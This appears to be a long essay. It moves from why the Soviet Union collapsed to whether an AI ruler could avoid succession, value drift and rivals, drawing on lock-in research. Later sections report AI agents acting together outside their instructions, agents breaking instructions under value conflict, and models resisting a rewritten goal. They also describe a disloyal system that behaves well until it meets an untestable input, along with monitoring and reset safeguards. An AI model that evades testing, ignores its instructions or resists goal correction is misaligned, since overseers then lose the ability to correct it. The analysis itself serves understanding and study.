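Suppose *f* is 10, *s* is 3, *m* is 8, *e* is 6 and *p* is 5. The dictator will offer any reward up to 5, and the producer will work for anything over 1. If she stops believing in the punishment, *p* falls to zero and she wants more than 6. The dictator now does better to stop monitoring and accept low output and some theft. The economy collapses even though the factories and everyone's skills are unchanged. He could restore her fear by punishing her, but that would also reduce output, because a skilled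 worker produces less in a labour camp.

Harrison thinks the conditions for high output became harder to meet after Stalin. As workers became better educated, the state lost more output by dismissing or imprisoning one. Workers also knew more about Western living standards and expected better rewards. Planners found new products harder to check. Stalin's reputation for never giving way let his successors make threats that might have done the state more harm than good if carried out.

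In the summer of 1989 hundreds of thousands of coal miners went on strike, and the government gave them concessions instead of punishing them. Output had kept rising until then, but it fell by 12 percent in 1990. The timing fits the model well. Yuri Andropov's 1983 campaign against absenteeism, which improved effort for a few years, also supports the model.

Harrison also tests a rival explanation, that output fell because trade between the republics broke down. If so, the small republics, which depended most on trade, should have suffered more than Russia, but he finds only very weak evidence that they did. The effect of the strikes is harder to separate from that of the other upheavals of 1988–90, such as the end of party supervision in industry. The evidence for rising monitoring costs is also indirect. The share of workers in administration stayed at about 2 percent for decades, so Harrison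 relies instead on party membership, which grew from under 1 percent of adults in the early 1920s to 9 percent in the late 1980s.

Officials had even better opportunities than workers, because they controlled property. In *The Fundamental Problem of Command*, Harrison describes how anyone given an order and the resources to carry it out may be tempted to keep the resources. In *Stealing the State*, Solnick argues that Moscow's control over its officials was weak even before Gorbachev. When reform began, officials seized the assets they were supposed to manage, in the organisational equivalent of "a colossal bank run".

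In a bank run, each depositor rushes to withdraw money before the others empty the vaults. Soviet officials faced a similar choice. Suppose an official's career was worth 10 to him if the central government survived and nothing if it fell, and he could safely take assets worth 4. He would stay loyal as long as he thought the government had more than a 40 percent chance of surviving. Each colleague who took assets and escaped punishment lowered that estimate for everyone else. Officials of the party's youth league, for instance, moved its money into private businesses they ran. A firm response to the first thefts might have stopped the run, but later there might have been too few loyal officials to carry one out.

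### How the republics left

The political scientist Mark Beissinger found a process among the Soviet nationalities similar to Kuran's example of ten would-be protesters. In *Nationalist Mobilization and the Collapse of the Soviet State* (2002), he used records of thousands of demonstrations to show that protest in one republic encouraged protest in others. Estonians, Latvians and Lithuanians moved early. They had been independent between the world wars, and many of them regarded Soviet rule as an occupation. Their success made demanding independence look safer and more realistic to others, so later movements could succeed with fewer advantages.

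Moscow's use of force angered people without frightening them. Soldiers killed about 20 demonstrators in Tbilisi in April 1989, more than 100 people in Baku in January 1990 and 14 in Vilnius in January 1991, but each time Gorbachev stopped short of sustained repression.

The Central Asian republics had comparatively weak independence movements and left mainly because the union was already ending. Russia did far more to end it. In June 1990 the Russian parliament declared that its laws took precedence over Soviet ones, and a year later voters elected Boris Yeltsin president of Russia. His government then withheld taxes from the Soviet treasury, which could not replace the money. Ottoman notables had also withheld revenue from their central government, but none governed half of the empire's people, as Yeltsin's government did.

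Voters were less determined to leave the union than its collapse suggests. In March 1991 Gorbachev held a referendum on keeping a reformed union. Six republics refused to organise it, but in the rest 76 percent of those who voted said yes, and in Ukraine about 70 percent did. In August a group of his senior officials, including Yazov and the head of the KGB, detained him and declared a state of emergency. They failed to arrest Yeltsin, their troops did not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup was over in three days. On 1 December more than 90 percent of Ukrainian voters chose independence. The questions on the two ballots were different, but the second result would probably not have been so lopsided without the coup.

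### An older Andropov, another leader, a Chinese path

Andropov's kidneys failed in 1983, and nobody attributes this to Soviet politics, so we can imagine him healthy without changing much else in history. He would have been 77 in 1991. Harrison quotes the economist Vladimir Kontorovich as writing that if Andropov had lived longer, or Gorbachev had been less sure of himself, the Soviet system "might still be with us". As a former head of the KGB, Andropov would probably have punished strikers and kept the party in control of industry. That would have preserved the threat on which output depended in Harrison's model, but it would not have made investment more productive. The gains from his discipline campaign were small, and a successor would still have faced the same problems in the 1990s.

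Imagining a different leader in 1985 gives a cleaner comparison, because that is when reform began. The alternatives to Gorbachev included Viktor Grishin, who was 70 and ran the Moscow party, and Grigory Romanov, who was 62 and had run Leningrad's. Either would probably have tried to cut the cost of the empire eventually. Even Gorbachev's more conservative colleagues, Nikolai Ryzhkov and Yegor Ligachev, favoured a programme that Brooks and Wohlforth think put more weight on such cuts than his did. It is much harder to imagine Grishin or Romanov allowing free elections. Alexander Dallin, whom Harrison also quotes, thought that without Gorbachev the country would have "hobbled along". The historian Stephen Kotkin similarly argues in *Armageddon Averted* (2001) that the system was stagnant but stable in 1985 and could have survived for some time.

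Deng Xiaoping had meanwhile introduced markets in China without giving up one-party rule. Chris Miller argues in *The Struggle to Save the Soviet Economy* (2016) that Gorbachev's advisers studied these reforms and wanted to adopt some of them. Farm managers, industrial ministries and the defence industry were strong enough to resist similar changes, so Gorbachev bought them off with subsidies, which added to the deficit. On this account, his political reforms were partly an attempt to get round officials who were blocking his economic ones.

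Miller's argument makes the deficits look less like simple incompetence, but it may overstate how helpless Gorbachev was. He did abolish the party's industrial departments, which no interest group can have welcomed. Deng's policies would also probably have raised growth less in the Soviet Union than in China. About seven in ten Chinese workers were in farming when Deng began, and millions of them could move to more productive jobs, while the Soviet Union, if Allen is right, had used up its surplus rural labour by about 1970. China's leaders also responded differently to protest, sending the army against demonstrators in Beijing in June 1989, weeks before Gorbachev gave way to the miners.

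### Where the ruler mattered

The economic slowdown did not depend on a ruler's bad decisions or death, and would have happened under most of the men who could have led the Soviet Union. The same is probably true of the retreat from the arms race, though this is less certain. But the opening of politics depended on who held power after 1985. Gorbachev got the job early because his three predecessors died in quick succession, and the Politburo might well have chosen someone else if it had known his plans.

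The break-up of 1991 depended on several more decisions, only some of which were mistakes. Gorbachev misjudged the effects of printing money and of dismantling the party's controls before anything had replaced them. An abler leader with the same aims could have avoided those errors, and might have held most of the union together in a looser form. Gorbachev also refused to use mass violence, although he seems to have understood that it could keep the republics in the union, at least for a while. He was not willing to kill enough people to do it. Greater intelligence would not have changed that choice, so even an abler Gorbachev would probably have lost the Baltic republics. A more ruthless leader of ordinary ability might have kept them for years.

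No one knows how many more years the Soviet Union could have lasted. Harrison believes that rising costs would eventually have ended the command economy under any leader. But a state can outlive its command economy, as China's has.

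## Would an AI ruler escape succession, faction and loss of purpose?

After three Soviet leaders died in under three years, the Politburo chose Gorbachev without knowing what he planned. Engineers could copy an AI ruler, store it and restart it, so a state might never have to choose a successor. The fullest case for this is *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. It concludes that an institution of such systems could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

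### The case for a permanent ruler

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list four things that have destabilised governments and explain how AGI might remove each of them.

| Past source of instability | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Defeat ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years | A single government for the whole world |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed course after Stalin and Mao | A ruler that does not age, with copies in many places |
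| Change that favours new values | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | A lead so large that no invention lets a weaker group overtake it |
| Internal rebellion | Soldiers launch a coup or let one succeed | AI systems in place of soldiers, police and officials |

The argument needs four premises. People can store a goal without losing any of it, build AI staff that stay loyal to it, and correct any later drift away from it. The institution must also already dominate militarily and economically. Finnveden and colleagues regard the premises about storage and dominance as solid and those about loyalty and drift as less certain. They claim only that such an institution is feasible and say little about how likely anyone is to build one.

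Storage is the easiest premise to defend. A computer can keep several copies of each number and use the value that most of them hold. The chance of an error falls exponentially as engineers add copies. The hardware needed for each step of a computation grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a trillion steps need about twice as much per step as a million do. Engineers could also store a whole mind, which would preserve more than a written constitution can. Officials could restart the mind and ask what it thinks of a new technology, which nobody can do with the people who wrote the Bible.

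Bryan Caplan identified succession as the weak point of totalitarian states in a 2005 post on Econlib. He noted that the main ones did not last long. Hitler's regime lost a war, while the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan thought such regimes last only if the next leaders still believe in the system, but have to expose those future leaders to demoralising outside influences to keep up with freer rivals. He therefore feared "anything that helps solve the problem of succession" and any movement towards world government, which would remove the outside influences.

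Torigian's *A Hard Act to Follow* (2023) disputes the usual account of how Khrushchev and Deng won power, but both successions did bring more reform-minded leaders to office. Sandberg estimates that dictators would rule only about four years longer if they did not age. This is compatible with Caplan's argument, which concerns what the next ruler does with power rather than how long one ruler keeps it.

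The philosopher William MacAskill develops the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He imagines that in the 1950s Stalin had uploaded his mind, or trained an AI to imitate it closely, and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. He thinks that regime could have lasted indefinitely without outside interference. A dominant power could also assign an AGI to enforce a constitution, keep the original version in storage, and reload it from time to time to check that the working versions had not changed. MacAskill compares this to consulting the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of the Supreme Court.

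### Replacement by newer systems

An assassin would have to destroy every copy of an AI ruler at once. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that a human ruler could also direct an AI system to keep pursuing his goals after his death.

A ruler that cannot die can still become obsolete, because engineers would probably keep finding better designs. The ruler would have to ban these designs or adopt them. Finnveden and colleagues accept that an institution might rely on a less capable kind of AI because its goals are more stable. The institution might then have to watch researchers closely enough to stop them from building anything better. If the ruler adopts a better design instead, it hands power to a successor.

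Such a handover need not involve the rivalry between a king and his heir. A king loses something he values when his heir takes the throne, but an AI system whose only goal was to enforce a constitution would lose nothing by giving way to a better system with the same goal. Making sure that the goal is the same is difficult, and a successor with a different one would have the same reason as a crown prince to move against the ruler early.

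Testing works best when the testers are at least as capable as the system they test, because they can then foresee how it might recognise a test, but a successor worth having would be more capable than its testers. Finnveden and colleagues suggest making each new system only slightly stronger than the last and having many fast testers check each of its decisions. Even so, a disloyal system might behave well until it met an input that no tester could produce, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factorise. The institution could put the system under supervision whenever such an input appeared, or examine its internal workings for hidden goals, though it is uncertain how well anyone will be able to read those workings in future AI.

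Each handover would have to be extremely reliable. A ruler that upgraded every ten years would go through 100,000 handovers in a million years. For its goal to have a 50% chance of surviving them all, the chance of failure at each one could be no more than about 7 in a million.

### Copies in place of officials

Human delegates have brought down many rulers, including emperors whose own generals rebelled. If AI systems with the ruler's goal did the work of soldiers and officials, a human conspirator would have nobody important to recruit. The systems could also watch everyone else. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that renting computing power probably equal to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, an AI overseer running day and night would have cost about $88,000 a year for each person watched. Computing prices have fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade,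 and at the slowest of those rates the cost would drop to about $2,400 after twenty years. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough. MacAskill adds that a regime able to design its citizens' preferences would not need to watch them.

Copies of a ruler are not automatically loyal to one another because, as Finnveden and colleagues point out, many human goals refer to the person who has them. In MacAskill's example, if Stalin wants to rule, each copy of him wants to rule in person, and a Politburo of these copies might be more dangerous to its leader than the real one was. Copies avoid this conflict only if they share a goal that does not refer to any particular copy, such as enforcing a constitution.

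Copies with a shared goal could still come to disagree. One that has run the treasury for twenty years will have learned different things from one that has commanded the army. At first they might disagree only about facts, which they could settle by sharing information. The disagreement becomes more serious if experience has changed how each interprets the goal. Finnveden and colleagues therefore prefer to have a central authority interpret the goal, while all the other systems aim to do what it intends. This reduces the risk of conflict between regions or departments but creates a single point of failure. They suggest having several interpreters, somewhat like a council of ministers, who settle their differences before anyone acts.

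Copies that agreed with each other might still not obey anyone else. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on AI agents that had acted together outside their instructions. Those agents were far less capable than an AI ruler's staff would be, but greater ability alone would not make a group more obedient.

This risk is greatest for a human ruler with AI servants. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that authoritarian states are as likely as democratic ones to lose control of the AI they build into government, partly because sanctions neither motivate nor deter an autonomous algorithm. In Harrison's account, the Soviet economy depended on workers who feared punishment. A ruler who could not frighten his AI staff would have to rely entirely on their design. Veitch's argument is legal and philosophical, and he does not test any system. He also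 describes present methods of building AI, whereas Finnveden and colleagues assume that a powerful institution has had plenty of time to find better ones.

### A perfect file and a changing goal

Value drift is unintended change over time in the goals an agent or institution pursues. Error correction protects only against faults in storage and calculation, so it cannot prevent value drift. A ruler has to learn about new circumstances, and new information may change what it does even if it processes that information correctly.

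An AI ruler with the goal "preserve democracy" could store those words unaltered for ten thousand years while meeting kinds of citizen, vote and persuasion that its designers never imagined. It would have to decide what the words meant in each new case, and many small, reasonable decisions could add up to something the designers would have rejected. An AI system with its goal in a separate, fixed part of the program might avoid some of this drift. But humans seem to store their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and if AGI does the same, learning about the world could change its values too.

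Some changes of mind are improvements, so an institution needs a way to tell drift from learning. Finnveden and colleagues propose three warning signs:

- The system's aims contradict something that the original stated clearly.
- An earlier version of the system, after hearing a fair summary of the later version's aims, is confident that it has broken a rule it was never meant to break.
- The system reaches different conclusions when it hears the same arguments in a different order.

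These tests would catch sudden or careless changes. A slow change might pass if each version accepted the next, so the institution would have to keep comparing new versions with the original.

### Goal drift in present AI agents

Researchers have begun to measure drift in language models, which are AI systems trained mainly on text. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested four models as managers of a simulated investment fund. Each model was given a goal, such as maximising profits, and then received news and emails that favoured another, such as cutting carbon emissions. The messages never directly told it to change its goal. The drift score was the drop in the share of the budget that the model invested in line with its goal, compared with a run without pressure, so a fall from 80 to 60 percent gave a score of 0.2.

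Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the instructions simply told the models to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions. Emphatic instructions to pursue only one goal reduced drift significantly. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the hardest setting, but every model drifted somewhat. The models also drifted more if they had first spent a long time on a temporary goal. This is an early hint of intrinsification, the danger that a system comes to treat a means, such as gaining money or power, as its permanent aim.

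Later models did much better on the same test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model except GPT-4o-mini, an older one they included for comparison. They then gave the newer models the portfolio and past decisions of a GPT-4o-mini agent that had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to their goal before, continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the original goal, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a harder version with a longer record.

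Coding agents showed a different pattern in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026). They readily broke instructions that conflicted with values such as security and privacy, but resisted pressure to abandon those values. Violations tended to increase over time, so a system that obeyed at first might later stop. An AI ruler's deep values might likewise be hard to change, but it might also disregard legitimate instructions that conflict with them.

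All of this is weak evidence about a far more capable system. The models got their goals from instructions rather than training. Each step in the trading test stands for three months, so 30 steps cover seven and a half simulated years, and the models did not keep learning as a ruler would. Ten runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate as high as one in four. The improvement between the two trading studies suggests that the simplest kind of drift may disappear as models get better. The handover result may be more likely to persist, because any successor needs its predecessor's records to govern and could learn the wrong lesson from them.

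### What the safeguards cost

The most direct safeguard is to reset systems often to a state that testers have checked. Finnveden and colleagues accept that constant resets would make competent government impossible, because a system that forgets everything cannot manage a long project. They would reset systems that do routine jobs, let others gain experience under supervision, and restart the original version for important decisions.

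A ruler just restored from storage, however, depends completely on what others tell it, like a dictator who hears about the harvest only from his governors. It has also missed everything since its last reset. The proposed answer is to restart several copies, give each a different summary of the situation and let them compare conclusions. This would expose a biased summary, as long as at least one summary contained the truth.

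Voting among copies works well against random mistakes. If each copy misjudges one case in 100, independently of the others, a majority of three will be wrong in about 3 cases in 10,000 and a majority of five in about 1 in 100,000. But copies of one system are likely to share its weaknesses. If one case in 1,000 contains an argument that misleads every copy, the vote on that case will be wrong however many copies there are. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that voting would remove effectively random drift. Copies with more varied experience would make mistakes more independently, but they would also be more likely to diverge.

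An institution that was very afraid of drift could avoid situations that might cause it. It could refuse to consider certain arguments, stop research in philosophy or, in the extreme case, halt technological and social change. Because this option exists, Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a society could last for millions of years on Earth. But halting change would mean giving up new medicines, economic growth and any moral progress that depends on new ideas. A halt that came too early would also leave the society unable to escape when the Earth became uninhabitable. And only a ruler without serious rivals could safely halt change.

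Finnveden and colleagues note that AI systems might deserve moral consideration, in which case repeatedly resetting them and putting them through stressful tests could also do great harm. They discuss these methods anyway because unscrupulous rulers might use them.

### Mistakes that outlast everyone

The better these safeguards work, the longer they preserve any errors in the original system. A reset removes faults the system has picked up since its last check, but it restores the ones it started with. If the founders defined the goal badly, every restarted judge will enforce the bad definition.

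In human states, a new ruler often corrects such errors, as Jiaqing did when he removed Qianlong's favourite, Heshen. An AI ruler might not share Qianlong's reluctance to admit a mistake, and it could review its policies more often than any emperor did. That would help it correct policies that failed by its own standards, but not flaws in the standards. MacAskill recalls Max Planck's idea that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them, and suggests that moral progress may partly depend on the same process. He also worries that people may one day be able to edit their own minds to make a religious or political belief permanent.

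The trading tests contain two small examples of old decisions that were hard to reverse. In the longest handover test, most of the models that Menon and colleagues studied recognised the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the unsuitable shares they already held. Halfway through another test, the researchers rewrote a model's instructions to give it the opposite goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one. A version of Claude that reasoned at length before acting usually switched, so better reasoning may help. The problem still matters for an AI ruler, because people who wanted to correct its goal would be asking it to make this kind of change.

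Founders could leave some routes to change open. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists every influence except a few approved ones, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This seems much better than fixing every value at the start, but each approved route has to be safe from capture. For example, if the regime had designed the population, people could vote freely and still never disagree with it.

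### What a million years requires

If the yearly hazard *h* is constant, even odds of lasting a million years require

*h* = ln 2 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.0000007,

or about 7 in 10 million a year. The empires in Arbesman's data ended at about 6,500 times that rate. The limit covers every kind of failure, including drift, faction, rivals and natural disasters. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or its civilisation, which would by itself slightly exceed the limit if machines were equally vulnerable.

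A ruler could reach this level of safety gradually. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government secure for ten years uses that time to become secure for the next twenty, then for forty, and so on. If it has a 10 percent chance of failing in each period, its chance of surviving the 17 periods needed to pass a million years is about 17 percent (0.9¹⁷). If the chance of failure instead halves each period, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, it has about an 81 percent chance of never failing. Its long-term survival therefore depends largely on whether it can keep reducing its risks faster than new ones appear.

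Tests could hardly confirm that a ruler had become safe enough. Testers would need about 4.3 million simulated years without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that the yearly chance of failure was below 7 in 10 million. They could run many simulations at once, but the result would apply only to the kinds of situation they included.

Many people doubt that any institution could last so long, since human societies have always changed. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles, and that the main causes of past change, such as death and new inventions, may end. His comparison shows that a long period of change can stop, but people design roulette wheels so that the ball settles, and nobody knows whether societies have a comparable resting place. Finnveden and colleagues admit that they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift.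 They think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years if it met no aliens, but they say their argument robustly supports only a probability of at least 20 percent.

Other doubts concern the assumption of a single dominant ruler. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his essay, asked what would happen if several undying rulers had conflicting values. They might compete until natural selection, rather than anyone's original plan, determined which values survived. The economist Robin Hanson has described a similar future in which groups spreading through space vary and compete. MacAskill's main answer is that defence might become so much easier than attack that each ruler could keep what it had. That is possible, but defenders' past advantages, such as castles, did not last.

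80,000 Hours puts the chance of a lasting totalitarian regime below 1 percent, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Such a regime would have to arise, dominate much of the world and then entrench itself, and each step would meet resistance. The estimate is very uncertain, and it does not cover AI rulers that are not totalitarian.

An AI ruler could outlast most empires even if it lasted far less than a million years. If its risk of ending were 0.1 percent each year, it would have a 74 percent chance of lasting three centuries, even though that risk is more than a thousand times the limit for lasting a million years.

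## Which impersonal forces would still act on an AI ruler?

An AI ruler could avoid every succession crisis and still lose its position to a rival that grew faster. Uneven growth, the spread of techniques, shortages and disasters do not arise from a ruler's age or mistakes, so a ruler that never aged or made mistakes could still face them. How many it faced would depend mostly on whether it had independent rivals.

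### Rivals with AI of their own

If an AI ruler had rivals, the mechanism that Gilpin and Kennedy described would work on it much as it worked on human rulers. AI could also make a rival better at using the leader's techniques than most latecomers have been. In the catch-up formula, the length of a lead depends on the gap between the two growth rates. If AI added five percentage points to both rates, the lead would last as long as before. If AI multiplied both by ten, a rival that was already growing faster would catch up in a tenth of the time.

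Some writers expect the opposite, that the leader would pull ahead permanently. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this the dominance doctrine. It holds that once AI systems do most AI research, the speed of progress depends on how good those systems are. The leader has the best ones, so it improves fastest, and even a small lead keeps growing.

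Tom Davidson works out an economic version in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If AI and robots could do all work, a country could turn its output directly into more labour, which would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − *k*Y₀*t*),

where Y₀ is output at the start, *t* is time in years and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so a larger economy grows faster. Here is what happens if one country starts with twice the output of another and *k* is 0.01.

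| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's output | Follower's growth rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 percent | 1 | 1 percent | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 4 percent | 1.3 | 1.3 percent | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 10 percent | 1.7 | 1.7 percent | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 100 percent | 2.0 | 2.0 percent | 51 |

The equation gives infinite output in year 50, so it must fail before then. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth significantly. Even *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which predicts that AI will bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade, says progress will be less explosive in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

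### Could anyone copy fast enough?

Davidson considers several objections to his argument. One is that a country with a quarter of world output could not, on its own, outgrow everyone else, because the others could trade with each other and grow faster as a bloc. It would need more than half of world output. He thinks the leader in AI might reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States from about 25 percent to about 70. Another objection is that no country makes everything it needs, and recreating the supply chain for advanced chips would be very costly. But a leader could withdraw from trade gradually, and an economy growing that fast would soon make up the loss.

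Davidson is fairly convinced by the objection that techniques spread to rivals. Rivals could train their own systems on the answers of any AI the leader sold, and take apart any robot or chip they could buy. To stop this, the government would have to forbid many profitable sales. He doubts the United States would do so, because its companies compete for foreign customers and many Americans would object to shutting out other democracies.

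An AI ruler might not have that difficulty. Davidson suggests that a small group could block such sales if it seized power and had obedient AI systems running the government and much of the economy. A state ruled by a single AI would be at least as well coordinated. The argument for a permanent lead is therefore stronger for an AI ruler than for any existing government, though the ruler would still have to give up the income from trade.

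When Davidson's essay appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one reader replied that rivals would copy the leader's technology too slowly to matter. If the leader advanced at 100 times the normal speed, foreign engineers would still need months to understand a new product, and by the time they had built their own version, it would be obsolete. At that speed, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress. Davidson answered that AI should speed up copying as much as invention, since a copier has clues that an inventor lacks. The reader assumed that nobody else would have comparable AI for at least some months, while Davidson assumed that other countries could buy or build something close to it.

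Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, raised a different objection in the same discussion. The United States cannot dominate Russia or North Korea because both have nuclear weapons, even though its economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. Davidson agreed that his essay should have addressed this. He speculated that a country so far ahead would eventually find a way to stop its rivals from retaliating. If it did not, those rivals would remain independent and might catch up later.

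Rivals could catch up if the leader ran out of things to invent. Davidson expects that a country at the limits of technology would stop growing while others continued to copy it, much as growth slows at the top of Gilpin's S-shaped curve. The leader could prevent this by claiming most of the solar system's resources while it was still ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled the rest would have an advantage that rivals could not overcome by copying its technology.

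### Four months behind

Today's AI companies provide some evidence of how fast techniques spread. Many sell access to their best models but keep the models themselves private. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research group Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind private ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six when they required the open model to score strictly higher.

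Other estimates are similar or somewhat longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven for reasoning about furniture assembly. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports a British government estimate of four to seven months, down from an earlier range of six to ten. Edwards and Emberson warn that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones. According to *How far behind are open models*, the real gap may be almost twice as long as public tests suggest.

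Even eight months would be much shorter than the four years the Soviet Union took to match the American atomic bomb. But the protection a lag gives depends on how much the leader improves in that time. A rival four months behind has 79 percent of the leader's capacity if that capacity doubles every year, but only one-sixteenth if it doubles every month.

The lag might also be much longer for a leader that kept its systems secret. The measurement starts when a company releases a model, and companies do not always release their best ones. Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes how developers with less computing power keep up by inventing their own methods, copying rivals' methods from published hints and departing staff, and training on the answers of stronger models. Ho thinks training on a rival's answers helps most, perhaps cutting the computing power needed several-fold,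 though probably not enough to make up for having a tenth as much. A ruler that let no outsider use its systems would prevent rivals from training on their answers, and its AI staff would not leave to work for a competitor.

Secrecy would not completely stop techniques from spreading. Ho notes that a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. A rival that knows only that something is possible still has a reason to look for it. A leak may also be impossible to undo. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, regards the release of a dangerous open-weight model as an irreversible risk because nobody can recall the copies. The four-month figure is good evidence that techniques spread quickly between companies that sell to the public, but weak evidence about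 how quickly they would spread from a state that hides its best systems.

### A ruler without rivals

A single world government would have no rivals to overtake it, but it could create some by settling other star systems. Exchanging messages with even the nearest star would take more than eight years, whereas Valens needed about two months to exchange messages with the Danube. A settlement there would therefore have to govern itself in any emergency. Copies of the ruler could govern the settlements, but the central government could not quickly correct any drift in their values.

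Finnveden and colleagues recognise this danger in their work on lock-in. They think a dominant institution would have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a competing power, or leaving its territory to settle elsewhere in space. They also point out that if many independent groups set off in different directions, governing them together could become permanently impossible. A ruler might therefore have to choose between gaining the resources of distant places and keeping control over whoever lived there.

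Uneven growth could also continue inside a world state. Suppose a company, a family or a group of AI systems owns 1 percent of all resources, and its holdings grow by one percentage point a year more than everyone else's. It will own half of everything after about 460 years (ln 99/0.01). No human dynasty has planned that far ahead with much success, but an AI ruler expected to last for millennia would have to take the problem seriously. Taxes or limits on wealth could easily close a gap of one point if the ruler acted before the group was strong enough to refuse. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution could manage this because its loyal AI systems would far outnumber all others. Amadori and colleagues are less sure that the winner of an AI race could stay internally stable.

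Physical limits would still constrain an AI ruler. Using all of the sun's energy, instead of the share that reaches the Earth, would allow output to grow about a billionfold, if output rises in proportion to energy and materials do not run out first. That growth would take about 700 years at 3 percent a year, or 30 years if output doubled every year. Afterwards, the ruler could no longer fund new commitments from growth, and one group could gain only if another lost. A state can be stable without growth, but it has less to offer discontented groups. Over vastly longer periods, usable energy would run out, which Finnveden and colleagues count among the few things that would end even a dominant institution.

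### Revenue and rank among AI administrators

An AI ruler seems more likely to remove elite overproduction than any other structural cause of decline. It could build only as many administrators as it had work for and switch off any it no longer needed. If the administrators did not want rank for its own sake, there would be no frustrated candidates like Hong Xiuquan to lead a rebellion.

A weaker form of competition might survive, because even loyal departments that wanted only to do their jobs could together need more computing power than the state had. If ten departments could each make good use of 15 percent of the supply, their requests would add up to 150 percent. The ruler could settle this by deciding which work mattered most. This competition would become dangerous only if a department could take what it wanted or hide what it had, which depends on whether the copies stay loyal.

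A human ruler with AI servants could have a worse problem with human elites. If 200 qualified people compete for 100 posts and AI systems take over 90 of those posts, the number of candidates per post rises from two to 20, even though the number of qualified people has not changed. Those who lost their careers would have the same grievance as failed examination candidates in Qing China. They would have less power to act on it if AI systems also ran the army and the tax office.

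Fiscal strain would probably be harder to escape. AI administrators need electricity, chips and repairs, and a ruler with rivals would also have to pay for defence. Cheap and honest administrators would help. The Ottoman treasury, for example, lost much of its revenue to tax collectors. But even a state that collects taxes well can promise more than it can afford. Goldstone's stress index multiplies its three factors, so without a discontented elite it would stay close to zero even if the deficit was enormous. That low score follows from the formula and is not very reassuring, because a bankrupt state can lose a war without having a revolution.

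### Disasters and identical systems

Keeping copies at distant sites protects an AI ruler well against local disasters. If a fire, flood or earthquake has a 1 percent chance of destroying each of five sites in a century, the chance of losing all five to separate accidents in that century is about 1 in 10 billion (0.01⁵). Finnveden and colleagues think natural events threaten civilisation as a whole mainly by filling the sky with dust for a few years, and a prepared AI state could survive that on energy that did not depend on the sun. But its human subjects would still need food, and a ruler who depended on their work could run short of labour and revenue, as Justinian did.

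The calculation for five sites assumes that they fail independently. If there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fault that disables every copy at once, the total risk is about 1 in 10,000, and adding a hundred more sites would not reduce it. Software already has this weakness. Epoch AI reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. Such an attack can work on any copy that still has the flaw. Epidemics rarely kill everyone, partly because people differ, but identical systems might all be vulnerable to the same fault or attack.

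Different AI models can also make the same errors of judgement. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Two related models from Meta did so 97 percent of the time. Two models from Google and the company Writer did so more than 99 percent of the time on one set of tests, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. More accurate models tended to have more strongly correlated errors.

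An earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models had answered wrongly. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, about 23 percent of them should have picked the most popular one. The actual share varied by question, spread fairly evenly between 23 and 100 percent.

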